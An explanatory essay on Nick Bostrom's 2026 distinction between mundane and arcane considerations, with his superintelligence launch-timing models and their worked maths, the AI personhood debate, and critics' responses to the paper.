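# Mundane and arcane considerations in long-term prioritisation: what a policy analysis of the far future may set aside

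## What the distinction says and where it comes from

In the study of humanity's long-term future, mundane considerations are those that most educated people would understand and not find outlandish. Arcane considerations are all the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, former director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the terms in a 2026 working paper on when to build superintelligence, meaning an AI system far beyond human ability in nearly every field. The paper leaves out arcane considerations, and he needed a name for them.

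Suppose a government commissions a study of the same subject. The analysts will estimate the chance of a catastrophe, the number of lives that better medicine would save and the losses from each year of delay. The chance that we live in a computer simulation could also affect the answer if it is more than negligible, because how long our world lasts might then depend on whoever runs the simulation, though most officials would cut any mention of it. The analysts could put a number on that chance, ignore it, or name it and say that they are leaving it out. Bostrom does the last of these in his abstract, which lists simulation hypotheses among the things he sets aside. Setting a consideration aside, which philosophers also call "bracketing", means omitting it on purpose without claiming that it is false or unimportant.

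### The two realms

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) defines the mundane as the "ordinary kinds of secular considerations" that most educated modern people would understand and would not regard as weird. This test takes the postulated technology as given, so readers grant that superintelligence is possible and could cure ageing before asking whether the rest of the argument sounds odd. An analysis in which people can expect to live another 1,400 years therefore counts as mundane.

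The arcane gets no definition of its own. It is whatever remains, and Bostrom conveys it through eight examples and an "and whatnot":

- anthropics: what we can infer about the world from the fact that we exist, or exist at this place and time;
- simulation theory: whether our world is a computer simulation that some more advanced civilisation runs;
- aliens: whether other civilisations exist, and what their existence would mean for our plans;
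- trade between superintelligences: bargains that such systems might strike with one another, perhaps without ever being in contact;
- theology: whether there is a god, and what would follow for us if there were;
- noncausal decision theories: theories on which a choice can gain support from outcomes that it correlates with but does not cause;
- digital minds with moral status: software whose interests would matter for their own sake;
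- infinite ethics: how to compare outcomes that contain infinitely many people or infinite value.

Arcane considerations would enter a policy study at different points. A claim about aliens could be one more estimate alongside the estimate of catastrophe. A noncausal decision theory would change how analysts turn their estimates into a recommendation, and infinite ethics could undermine the summing of benefits and harms that the recommendation depends on. Including them all would therefore mean making several different kinds of change to a study.

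Bostrom calls arcane considerations "relevant and important" in the 2026 paper, and he has written on anthropics, the simulation argument, infinite ethics and digital minds, in some cases over more than two decades. He says he leaves the arcane out because it is harder to deal with and because introducing it at the start would obscure some simpler points. On his website, he says he generally works this way, isolating a part of the problem where progress looks possible, making that progress, and then returning to see whether another part has become tractable. He adds that people who read only one such part tend to mistake it for his overall view.

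Most of the arcane considerations were listed together before they had that name. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in Oxford, Bostrom (2014) went through areas in which an undiscovered argument might still upset everyone's priorities. The slides list "counterfactual trade", "simulation stuff", "infinite paralysis", aliens, anthropics and "subroutines", which are processes inside an AI system that might turn out to have moral status. These roughly cover six of the eight examples of 2026; theology and noncausal decision theory are the additions. The slides also include items that most people would find ordinary, such as information hazards (true information that causes harm when it spreads). Bostrom told the audience that the areas ran from the general and abstract to the kind that ordinary reasoning can handle. This is close to the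 later distinction, but it is a gradient with no dividing line.

He used the word "mundane" in 2014, but in a different sense. He said that the question of whether insects can suffer arises within the more mundane sphere, where we leave out the resources of the wider universe and think only about the Earth. Settling distant galaxies is not mundane in that sense, but it can be under the 2026 definition, because it follows from technology that the reader has already accepted.

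### Whose interests count

In the 2026 paper, Bostrom also chooses whose interests to count, a choice easily confused with the one about arcane questions. On the person-affecting view, as Bostrom uses the term, only the interests of people who already exist matter. The impersonal view also counts the interests of everyone who might come to exist, depending on what we do. The salient fact on the person-affecting view is that each of us is going to die, whereas the end of humanity matters more on the impersonal view because it would also prevent all future generations from existing.

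This choice can reverse a recommendation even when arcane considerations are set aside. In Bostrom's 2026 models, which count only existing people, launching superintelligence early is often best even when the risk of catastrophe is high. He notes in the same paper that his "Astronomical Waste" (2003) took an impersonal perspective and reached a very different result: even a very long delay in technological development can, in theory, be best if it lowers the risk of losing the future altogether.

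Much of the anger at the 2026 paper concerns whose interests it counts. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström puts the definition of the mundane in a footnote and focuses his criticism on the restriction to people alive today, because he, like many others, cares about future generations. His objection is separate from that of a reader who thinks we probably live in a simulation, and changing the model to answer one would not answer the other.

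The two choices together give four kinds of analysis, which Bostrom's work covers unevenly. He has described "Astronomical Waste" and "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) as working mostly from a mundane impersonal perspective. He has not classified any of his papers as arcane in this way, but "Infinite Ethics" (2011) fits the arcane impersonal kind because it examines what happens to theories that add up the good and bad in the whole world if the world contains infinitely many happy and unhappy people.

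Bostrom addresses arcane questions under the person-affecting view only in a footnote. He remarks that, once arcane facts are considered, the expected remaining lifespan of people now alive may be infinite both with and without superintelligence. He does not say which facts he has in mind, though an afterlife would make it infinite, as would a simulator who restores the dead. He uses his models to assess whether superintelligence would lengthen our expected lives, but if the expectation is infinite either way, that comparison no longer distinguishes between the options.

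| | Person-affecting view (existing people only) | Impersonal view (possible future people as well) |
|---|---|---|
| **Mundane considerations** | *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) | "Astronomical Waste" (2003); "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) |
| **Arcane considerations** | No full study; a footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* | "Infinite Ethics" (2011), which does not address the timing of superintelligence |

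"AI Creation and the Cosmic Host" (2024), to which Bostrom refers readers when he sets arcane considerations aside, is hard to place. It concerns norms that might rest on the preferences of powerful beings elsewhere in the cosmos. Such a standard is based neither on the interests of existing people nor on the interests of everyone.

It is doubtful that Bostrom will fill the gaps. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was public by February 2026, when the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted its abstract in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). In a preface to the copy on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom explains that he had also planned an impersonal analysis but, to keep the length down, left it for future work "which might never get done". He commits to even less on arcane considerations, saying only that later work may possibly address them. In August 2026 the forum copy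 was still labelled "Version 1.0", and there has been no sign since of a revision or an arcane sequel. The wording differs slightly between the two copies in circulation. In the one on Bostrom's website, it becomes "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while in the forum copy it becomes "plausible".

### Expected value, existential risk and longtermism

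Arguments about the far future, mundane or arcane, nearly always rely on expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the 2014 talk, Bostrom illustrates this with a vote in a national election. A single vote almost never decides the result, but the result affects millions of people. Suppose the chance of casting the decisive vote is one in five million and the better candidate would improve the lives of fifty million people. The vote then benefits ten people in expectation, which may well justify the effort of voting. An improbable outcome can therefore matter if the stakes are high enough. Most arcane arguments depend on this reasoning, and so does much of the ordinary case for caring about distant generations.

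An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In the talk, Bostrom bases the idea on the view that humanity's condition is unstable over long periods. On this view, humanity will sooner or later either fall below its present range of capability and die out, or rise above it, reach technological maturity and spread through the part of the universe within its reach. That part is vast, but the universe's expansion makes it finite. An existential catastrophe loses the value we could have created there, either because we go extinct or because we gain all those resources and then fail to use them for anything good.

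Bostrom derives a rule of thumb from this, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He compares it to the method of a chess program, which cannot calculate every line to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and scores the position by rough signs such as material and king safety. Maxipok is a similar rough measure for someone who wants to do the most good but cannot trace the consequences across billions of years. Bostrom says it will sometimes give the wrong answer, for instance if some futures would be far worse than extinction.

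Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism is the view that it is the main one. Häggström counts "Astronomical Waste" and "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" among its founding literature. He quotes a stark example of the reasoning from the second paper, Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point has an expected value at least a hundred times that of a million human lives.

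A millionth of a percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, and a hundred times a million lives is 10⁸ lives. For such a small reduction in extinction risk to save that many lives in expectation, the future must contain at least 10¹⁶ lives. If only the roughly eight billion people alive today count, the same reduction saves about eighty lives in expectation. The act and its probability of success are unchanged, but its value has fallen by a factor of more than a million, and nothing arcane has entered the calculation. Measuring how an arcane question affects a ranking of priorities therefore requires holding the choice between the two views fixed, because the effect of switching views would otherwise hide the effect of the question.

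### Crucial considerations

In a 2014 talk, Bostrom defined a crucial consideration as one that would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts if we took it into account. His example is a hiker with a map and compass who is working out the best bearing and how much water to carry when she notices that the compass needle has come loose. Her earlier calculations had no connection with where north is. For someone trying to maximise a fixed standard of value, Bostrom defines a crucial consideration more precisely as one that radically changes the expected value of achieving some high-level subgoal, such as faster economic growth or slower progress in computer hardware.

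Crucial considerations can come in sequences that point in opposite directions, which Bostrom calls deliberation ladders. One such ladder concerns whether we should fund research into nanotechnology. We should, because it could bring better medicine and clean energy. But it could also yield new weapons of mass destruction, so we should not. If the technology is possible, however, somebody will develop it, and it is better that responsible people do. They are already ahead, though, so extra money would only shorten the time for preparing. But nobody prepares seriously until a big project is under way, and a project that starts early, from a lower base, takes longer and so leaves more time, which means we should push as hard as possible. Yet superintelligence could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could not remove the dangers of superintelligence, so it would be better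 for superintelligence to come first, and we should oppose the funding. Open opposition, however, would alienate the scientists whose cooperation we need. The conclusion has now reversed six times, and Bostrom sees no reason to think the ladder ends there.

Every step on that ladder is mundane, in that an educated reader can follow it without finding it weird if the technology is granted. The advice still reverses with each one, so keeping to mundane considerations does not guarantee a stable conclusion. Bostrom suspects that this instability is worst for people who try to maximise the good of everyone, everywhere, for all time. Billions of people have tried to live an ordinary good life and learned from the results, but nobody has comparable experience of steering a civilisation across billions of years. Most of what such a maximiser cares about also lies in places and periods that no one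 has seen.

An arcane question may be crucial or may make no difference to any decision. Bostrom thinks it matters a great deal which, writing on his website that if we are missing even one crucial consideration, our well-intentioned efforts might be making things worse. He also describes an intermediate category, the crucial consideration component, which is an idea or piece of evidence that settles nothing by itself but has a substantial chance of playing a central part in a later argument that does. The 2014 slide that listed simulations, aliens, anthropics and other topics described them as areas with candidates for crucial considerations or components, without sorting them into the two categories.

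## What makes a question arcane

Bostrom defines a mundane consideration as one that is secular, widely understood and not outlandish. Difficulty is not part of the definition, although it is one of his reasons for setting arcane considerations aside. A question can be hard without sounding strange, whether because no observation bears on it, because theorists disagree, or because nobody can tell what would follow from an answer.

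### Six properties that come apart

Some ideas are unfamiliar to most educated people but uncontroversial among those who work with them. One example is the observation selection effect, which arises when the way we gather evidence limits what we could have observed. A telephone poll misses people without telephones. Similarly, nobody would be here to study an asteroid impact that had wiped out our ancestors, so a count of past impacts on Earth may understate how often planets like ours suffer such disasters. Correcting for this bias is ordinary statistics, though the claim that our own existence biases the evidence can sound like mysticism at first. The disputes are over attempts to infer from our own existence how many humans there will ever be.

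Theology is nearly the opposite case, because it is familiar to almost everyone but not secular. Religious premises can also have definite consequences for policy. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) recounts that Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored an Ohio bill to declare AI systems incapable of consciousness, defends his certainty with the doctrine that only humans bear the image of God.

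Many untestable questions are respectable. No experiment could show whether nuclear deterrence prevented a third world war, yet governments base their defence plans on an answer and few people find the question weird. Bostrom's list of arcane considerations includes aliens, even though astronomers can look for them.

Population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, is one of the least settled areas of philosophy. If adding happy people always makes the world better, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a small, flourishing one. But if it never does, it is hard to explain why a painless end to humanity would be a loss beyond the loss to those who die. The subject is still not outlandish, since couples face a version of it when they wonder whether to have another child.

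A question is also not arcane just because it depends on a tiny probability of a huge loss. Governments pay astronomers to track asteroids that will almost certainly miss us. Arcane questions need not depend on tiny probabilities. A person can take the simulation hypothesis seriously because she thinks it fairly likely.

The sixth property is having no clear implications for what to do. Bostrom's arguments about nanotechnology have this property even though they are mundane, since someone who has followed all of them still does not know whether to fund the research. Some arcane theories have much clearer implications. Under certain noncausal decision theories, for instance, you should cooperate with an exact copy of yourself even when betraying it would leave you better off whatever the copy does.

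None of the six properties applies to all eight of Bostrom's examples. Even unfamiliarity does not, since aliens are familiar from films. The seven secular examples are alike in that most readers would be surprised to find them in a policy paper.

### Digital minds

Bostrom has treated digital minds as both a mundane and an arcane consideration. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), a book chapter finished in 2018, lists aims that deserve extra weight in policy if superintelligence is on the way. One is preventing "mind crime", meaning computation that is morally wrong because of what happens inside it, such as the mistreatment of a sentient mind.

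The three authors expected this to strike some people as silly, and they compared it to early laws against cruelty to animals, which were also mocked. They had practical reasons for concern. A suffering program might be unable to cry out or grimace, and it may be unclear what would count as harming it. Because programs are so easy to copy, one careless operator could quickly cause a great deal of suffering. Developers might even create such minds by accident, since training often generates large numbers of agents, many of them only half functional.

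Other parts of their discussion do not depend on whether software can feel. If a state gave some digital beings the vote, either on moral grounds or because they had become influential enough to obtain it, these voters could copy themselves and soon outnumber the humans. The state would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or accept that votes go to whoever can pay for copies. A civil servant who accepted that the technology was possible could follow this argument without any philosophy.

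A footnote in the same chapter assumes that we are not living in a simulation, or that ours will keep running for a considerable time after superintelligence arrives, and places the alternative beyond the scope of the paper. In 2018, then, the chapter set simulations aside but considered digital minds, whereas Bostrom listed both as arcane in 2026.

A difference in standpoint may explain the change. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only existing people, so it would leave out digital minds that nobody has created yet, even if everyone agreed that such minds matter. In an impersonal analysis, leaving them out could shrink the potential population by a factor of 10²³. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the resources within humanity's reach could support about 10³⁵ biological human lives over the remaining life of the universe, or about 10⁵⁸ digital human minds.

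The exclusion is hard to maintain even from the standpoint of existing people. Bostrom's 2026 paper mentions that superintelligence might make mind uploading possible, which is the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. With backup copies, uploading could allow lives far longer than the 1,400 years in his model, but he leaves it out to keep his assumptions conservative. Anyone who survived this way would be a digital mind, and presumably one with moral status, since she was a person with interests before the transfer. Readers who accept this technology have therefore already accepted one kind of digital mind with moral status. They may still find it strange to think that software that was never human could have moral status too.

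The evidence is mixed on whether most educated people do find that outlandish. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues including the philosopher David Chalmers, called on AI companies to prepare for the possibility that AI systems will be conscious or have moral status. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started a research programme on AI welfare in April 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches AI welfare research program* (2025). Its head, Kyle Fish, co-authored the 2024 report. Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* lists topics including when, if ever, the welfare of AI systems deserves moral consideration, how much their preferences and signs of distress might matter, and what practical, low-cost measures are available. Anthropic describes itself as "deeply uncertain" about many of these questions.

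Researchers outside the company also take the possibility seriously. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost, who directs an organisation called The Harder Problem, cites a survey of 582 AI researchers. Their median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. A possibility to which specialists give odds of about one in four is hard to call outlandish, but Bostrom's definition refers to the general educated public, not to AI researchers. Rost also notes that some critics regard uncertainty about AI consciousness as a corporate strategy for deflecting oversight, so a company's interest in the subject is weak evidence of what everyone else thinks.

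American state legislatures have also taken up the question, mostly to rule out AI personhood. AI Frontiers counts 12 states where legislators have introduced bills against it since 2022, and four (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) where such bills have become law. AI was almost an afterthought in the early bills, as public discussion at the time centred on opposition to environmentalism and animal rights. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to recognise AI as a person, and extends the same ban to bodies of water, weather and astronomical objects. Because the law groups AI with things like weather, it is poor evidence of what Utah's legislators thought about the interests of AI.

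Newer bills deal with AI directly. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" for all purposes under state law and prohibit marriage to them. The Oklahoma House voted 94 to 2 for a ban on AI personhood proposed by Cody Maynard. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, but also that people are asking whether these systems "rise to the level of sentience".

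Much of this legislation is about liability. Maynard wants to prevent companies from blaming their software for car crashes. A Kentucky lawmaker similarly wants to ensure that people who commit crimes with the help of AI don't escape responsibility (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). The Tennessee law, which the legislation tracker FastDemocracy dates to April 2026, excludes AI, software and machines of any type from the state code's definition of "person".

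Legal personhood can be separate from consciousness, as it is for companies. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whose work AI Frontiers cites, argue that it could be useful to let advanced AI systems own property and enter contracts, so that courts can hold them accountable. This is a mundane proposal, though it may be unwise.

The votes suggest that legislators understand the question of whether software could be a person, but not that many of them find a positive answer reasonable. The remark about the hammer suggests that some find it absurd. Some opponents argue the point in detail. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) do not dismiss artificial consciousness outright, but they argue in *The Rights Monster* that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely, and that even if today's leading systems were conscious, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood.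 Digital minds therefore probably pass the part of Bostrom's test that concerns understanding, but opinion is split on whether they are outlandish.

### Superintelligence becomes an official subject

Superintelligence was itself a fringe topic not long ago. In 2018, Bostrom and colleagues called it a "speculative" prospect, declined to argue that it was probable, and invited doubtful readers to treat the analysis as an intellectual exercise, though they cited surveys in which most machine-learning researchers thought human-level machine intelligence more likely than not by 2050 or 2060, with a 75 per cent chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that.

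By autumn 2026, the subject had reached the highest levels of politics. On 23 September, American lawmakers unveiled a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council the same day. Six days later, President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

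This change partly reflects evidence, since AI systems became far more capable over those eight years, but the basic argument changed much less. The 2018 text already warned that the risk of human extinction from superintelligence might not be very small, and it discussed races between developers and the need for international coordination. Anyone who ignored these warnings then because they sounded like science fiction lost several years in which to prepare.

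Bostrom's definition allows for this kind of shift by taking the technology as given, so a paper on when to launch superintelligence would have counted as mundane in 2018, just as it does now. But it doesn't allow for changes in views about God, moral status or rational choice. An adviser to a seventeenth-century king would have thought it normal to mention divine judgement when discussing policy. Bostrom excludes it with the words "secular" and "modern", which tie his definition to a period, so any list of arcane questions will need revising from time to time.

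### Deep uncertainty and discounting

Analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" when they know what might happen but cannot establish or agree on how likely it is. The danger from the first superintelligent system is an example. In one of his models, Bostrom supposes the decision-maker does not know whether the initial chance of catastrophe is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. He gives each figure equal weight, so the average is 50 per cent.

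Despite this ignorance, the situation is familiar, much like a regulator's with an untested drug. The regulator can order trials, and in Bostrom's model the best plan likewise depends on safety tests, launching early if the system keeps passing them and delaying if it keeps failing. The probability that we live in a simulation is also unknown, so a question can be both arcane and deeply uncertain. The difference is that nobody has a comparable series of tests for the simulation hypothesis.

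An analyst who discounts the future gives a benefit less weight the later it comes, regardless of how probable it is. Bostrom runs his model with annual rates of 1.5 and 3 per cent, among others, to represent people who simply care less about what happens later. At 3 per cent, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year of life today, and one a thousand years from now counts for about a ten-trillionth.

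Discounting the future removes some arcane questions, such as whether aliens already occupy the galaxies that our descendants might reach in a billion years. But it also removes mundane considerations about that period, and it leaves arcane questions about the near future. If a simulator might switch our world off next year, or if programs running today can suffer, no ordinary discount rate will make the problem negligible.

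### When a property justifies leaving a question out

A property of a question can justify leaving the question out only if it bears on how much including the question would improve the study. The clearest example is having no consequences for action. If every possible answer leaves the options in the same order, the analyst loses nothing by omitting the question, although somebody has to check that this is so. An unclear effect is different from no effect. If a consideration might weigh heavily for or against an early launch of superintelligence, and nobody knows which, an analyst who leaves it out will be too confident in the launch date they recommend.

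Difficulty of testing and disagreement among theorists are weaker reasons to set a question aside. They slow progress, which may justify postponing the question when a study has a deadline, but they don't affect how much the answer matters. An analyst who applied these reasons consistently would also have to set aside population ethics, yet nobody can compare futures with different populations without taking some position on it. Bostrom chooses a standpoint on population ethics and states it openly.

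Postponing a question also means leaving it open, which the laws on AI personhood do not do. Bostrom left digital minds out of one paper without settling anything about them, whereas the Missouri bill would declare in law that AI systems are not sentient. Rost objects that none of the state laws and bills he examined has an expiry date or a scientific review procedure. He suggests that legislators should have to renew such a law after ten years, or at least review it if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. Britain took a more flexible approach to animal sentience by creating a standing committee to advise Parliament as the science develops.

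Whether a tiny probability is a good reason to set a consideration aside depends on disputed questions about expected value. A premise being religious matters mainly in politics, where people of different faiths have to live with the decision.

Calling an idea unfamiliar or outlandish describes only how people react to it. Strange conclusions often come from a mistake in the argument, so it is reasonable to distrust them somewhat and look for the mistake, but sometimes there is none. An analyst who refuses to correct the asteroid impact record for selection effects because the idea sounds odd will get the wrong estimate.

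## A policy model with the arcane questions left out

Bostrom's 2026 models of when to launch superintelligence deliberately leave out every arcane question. They are simple enough for a reader to check the main results on a calculator and see which conclusions depend on the omission. Bostrom wrote the paper partly in answer to people who want to halt AI development, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a global ban. He replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, since about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and the rest of us will follow within decades. He compares our situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering surgery. The operation could kill her at once, but she does not have long to live without it.

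### Launch now or never

The first model has only two options, launching immediately and never launching. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. If a launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today. That risk is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

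(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds as long as x is below about 97 per cent.

Here x is the probability that everyone dies. The probability of misalignment, meaning that superintelligence pursues goals its makers did not intend, could be higher, because a misaligned system might leave many people alive. Bostrom suggests that even a 100 per cent chance of misalignment could be tolerable on these assumptions.

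The limit is so high because success would give people 1,400 more years of life. If it gave them 60, launching would raise life expectancy only at risks below 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be 67 per cent.

### How long to wait

In practice, developers could also wait. Safety research would make a later launch less dangerous, but people would go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom's second model weighs these effects against each other using four quantities:

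- m₀, the yearly death rate before launch, which is 1/40;
- m₁, the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400;
- p₀, the probability of catastrophe if the launch happened today;
- r, the continuous rate at which safety work reduces that probability, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt).

A person's expected remaining years are the years she can expect to live before the launch, plus 1,400 years multiplied by the chance that she is still alive at the launch and that it succeeds:

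E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best.

Suppose the risk is 50 per cent today and falls by 10 per cent of its current value each year. Then r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, the expression in brackets is about 2.68, and the best delay is about 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, and about a fifth of the people alive today have died waiting. Expected remaining life is about 910 years, compared with 700 for launching today and 40 for never launching. A delay of 30 years would cut the risk to about 2 per cent, but expected life would drop to about 670 years, less than for an immediate launch, because more than half of the people alive today would have died by then.

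The best time to launch is when the gain from another year of safety work no longer exceeds the loss. This point comes after 9.4 years. Waiting one more year would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5 per cent of people would die in that year. About four in five of them would have survived the launch, so the loss is also about two percentage points.

The same calculation gives a level of risk at which to launch, whatever the starting risk was. Repeating the calculation each year cannot postpone the launch forever in this model, because each new calculation starts from a lower risk. One reader had worried that each year's population would postpone it by the same number of years. Bostrom thinks endless delay is still possible in practice, if the people in charge are always healthy and young enough to prefer waiting.

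Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best delay is zero if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, because waiting achieves little, and about 12 months if it falls by 99 per cent a year. Rates in between give the longest delays. Bostrom's forum copy gives a delay of 14.3 years for a 95 per cent starting risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the same as for an 80 per cent risk. This appears to be a slip, since the formula gives about 31 years. In his preface, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

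### Discounting, caution and a late pause

Bostrom then adds further assumptions one by one. The table shows how they affect the worked case, in which a 50 per cent risk falls by 10 per cent a year.

| Assumptions | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Basic timing model | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3 per cent | 11.3 years |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| Also, people are averse to gambling with their lifespan | 8.4 years |

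The last assumption reflects how few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom concludes that such refinements do not overturn the basic result. This is true of the worked case, but discounting matters far more when safety research makes no progress. If the risk is 50 per cent and never falls, a discount rate of 3 per cent changes the best choice from launching at once to never launching. Most of the 1,400 years are then too distant to count for much, so the limit of 97 per cent in the first model drops to about 44 per cent. It rises to about 72 per cent if life after launch is twice as good.

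In the most elaborate models, the rate of safety progress varies. Bostrom expects moderate progress until developers have a system they could launch, rapid progress over the next weeks or months as researchers study that system, about another year of fast progress, and then a slowdown. The best plan is usually to pause for between a few months and a few years once the system exists. It can also be worth speeding up beforehand to reach the productive period sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends heavily on the assumption that safety research will be most productive just after the system arrives. He gives reasons for this assumption but no measurements. The advice would also change if doctors found another way to slow ageing. If we became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to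 wait 50 years.

### Where leaving out the arcane matters

In the basic timing model, raising life expectancy after launch above 1,400 years barely changes the best delay. The death rate after launch is already tiny next to the death rate before it, so reducing it almost to zero shortens the best delay in the worked case only from 9.4 to 9.1 years. Several readers called the 1,400 years arbitrary, and one claimed that a million years would have made immediate launch best in all but extreme cases, but the model's formula does not support that claim. Bostrom's decision to ignore mind uploading therefore makes little difference to this result.

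How long people would live without superintelligence matters much more. If they had 80 years left instead of 40, the best delay in the worked case would be about 15 years. As the number of years left approaches 1,400, the best delay grows without limit, because fewer and fewer people die during the wait.

The arcane questions matter here. If expected lifespans are infinite either way, as Bostrom's footnote allows, infinity replaces both 1,400 and 40 in the first model, and launching no longer increases expected lifespan, whatever the risk.

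The comparison with surgery relies on the same omission. A patient has reason to risk the operation because she will otherwise lose everything, but a patient who expects to live on after death would not describe her situation that way. Bostrom acknowledges in another footnote that people may disagree about the best launch date because they differ in their beliefs about non-mundane matters. Other arcane questions might not affect the date, but an analyst would have to add them to the model to find out.

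### Analysis or advice?

It is hard to tell how many readers took the paper as a recommendation. Marginal Revolution shared the abstract without comment. The abstract mentions both restrictions, but it opens with an unqualified version of the surgery analogy and omits the caveat, given near the end of the paper, that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In February 2026, Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* called the paper "a striking evolution in his thinking". It noted that Bostrom had focused on people alive today and set more speculative matters aside, but still presented the result as what he now argues.

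Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, blamed the way it was written. He argued that a writer who bases an analysis on one moral view should state the conclusions as conditional on that view, and that Bostrom repeatedly omits the condition. His example was a sentence in the conclusions where Bostrom calls surgery for a fatal illness "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

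The analogy with the patient fits only if the interests of existing people are all that counts. Each person alive today is like the patient, because each of us will die unless medicine improves enormously. But humanity as a whole could survive for a very long time without the operation, because new generations replace the old.

Bostrom asked whether he could have put the assumptions anywhere more prominent than the title, which includes the words "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". Habryka answered that existing people care about what happens after them, so readers would not take those words to exclude future generations.

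Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, predicted that people would quote the paper in a "motte-and-bailey way", which means defending a modest claim when challenged and returning to a bolder one afterwards. Here the modest claim would be that the calculation is correct on its assumptions, and the bolder one that AI development should speed up. Bostrom found the prediction plausible and said that people had treated much of his other writing the same way. He suspected that trying much harder to control his message would destroy whatever value his work has.

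He also said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as the view he would endorse all things considered. It could be one component of a better view, or one faction in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which rival moral theories share influence. This fits his usual practice of studying a problem one part at a time.

Häggström rejects this defence. He calls the passage in which Bostrom explains his restrictions "a kind of deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless advice as merely the output of a calculation. He also holds Bostrom responsible for what he publishes now and what he postpones, because a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the impersonal analysis does. He is deeply worried about policymakers reading the paper.

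Häggström illustrates how extreme the results are with cases in which immediate launch is best even at a 95 per cent risk of doom. In the basic timing model, this happens only if safety work achieves nothing, and with a discount rate of 3 per cent the best choice in the same situation is never to launch. Häggström says that the conclusions vary with the assumptions, but a reader who remembers only the 95 per cent figure will have a poor idea of what Bostrom found.

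Bostrom is entitled to work out the consequences of views he does not hold, as philosophers often do. But immediately after writing that his analysis supports no particular policy, he offers the line about the harbour to anyone who wants a practical upshot. That slogan is much easier to remember than the disclaimer, so Kulveit's worry seems justified.

### Whose interests, and which facts

Like Häggström, Habryka objected to the person-affecting view itself. He compared it to the outlook of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others to avoid it. He also pointed out that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked humanity's future for very slim chances of immortality. Another reader objected that many committed altruists hold person-affecting views because they doubt that creating new happy people helps anyone.

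Bostrom and Habryka also disagreed about how governments behave. Bostrom thinks governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on amenities for the present population than on nuclear waste or climate change, and they often leave large debts to their successors. Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people, but he considered this very different from not caring whether humanity dies out. He was confident that nearly any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all went on to lead happy lives. This is a good reply, because Bostrom's model contains no penalty for the end of humanity beyond the deaths of existing people.

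Even a small concern for future generations greatly changes the numbers. One forum reader proposed a test in which people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. In the worked case, they could then wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

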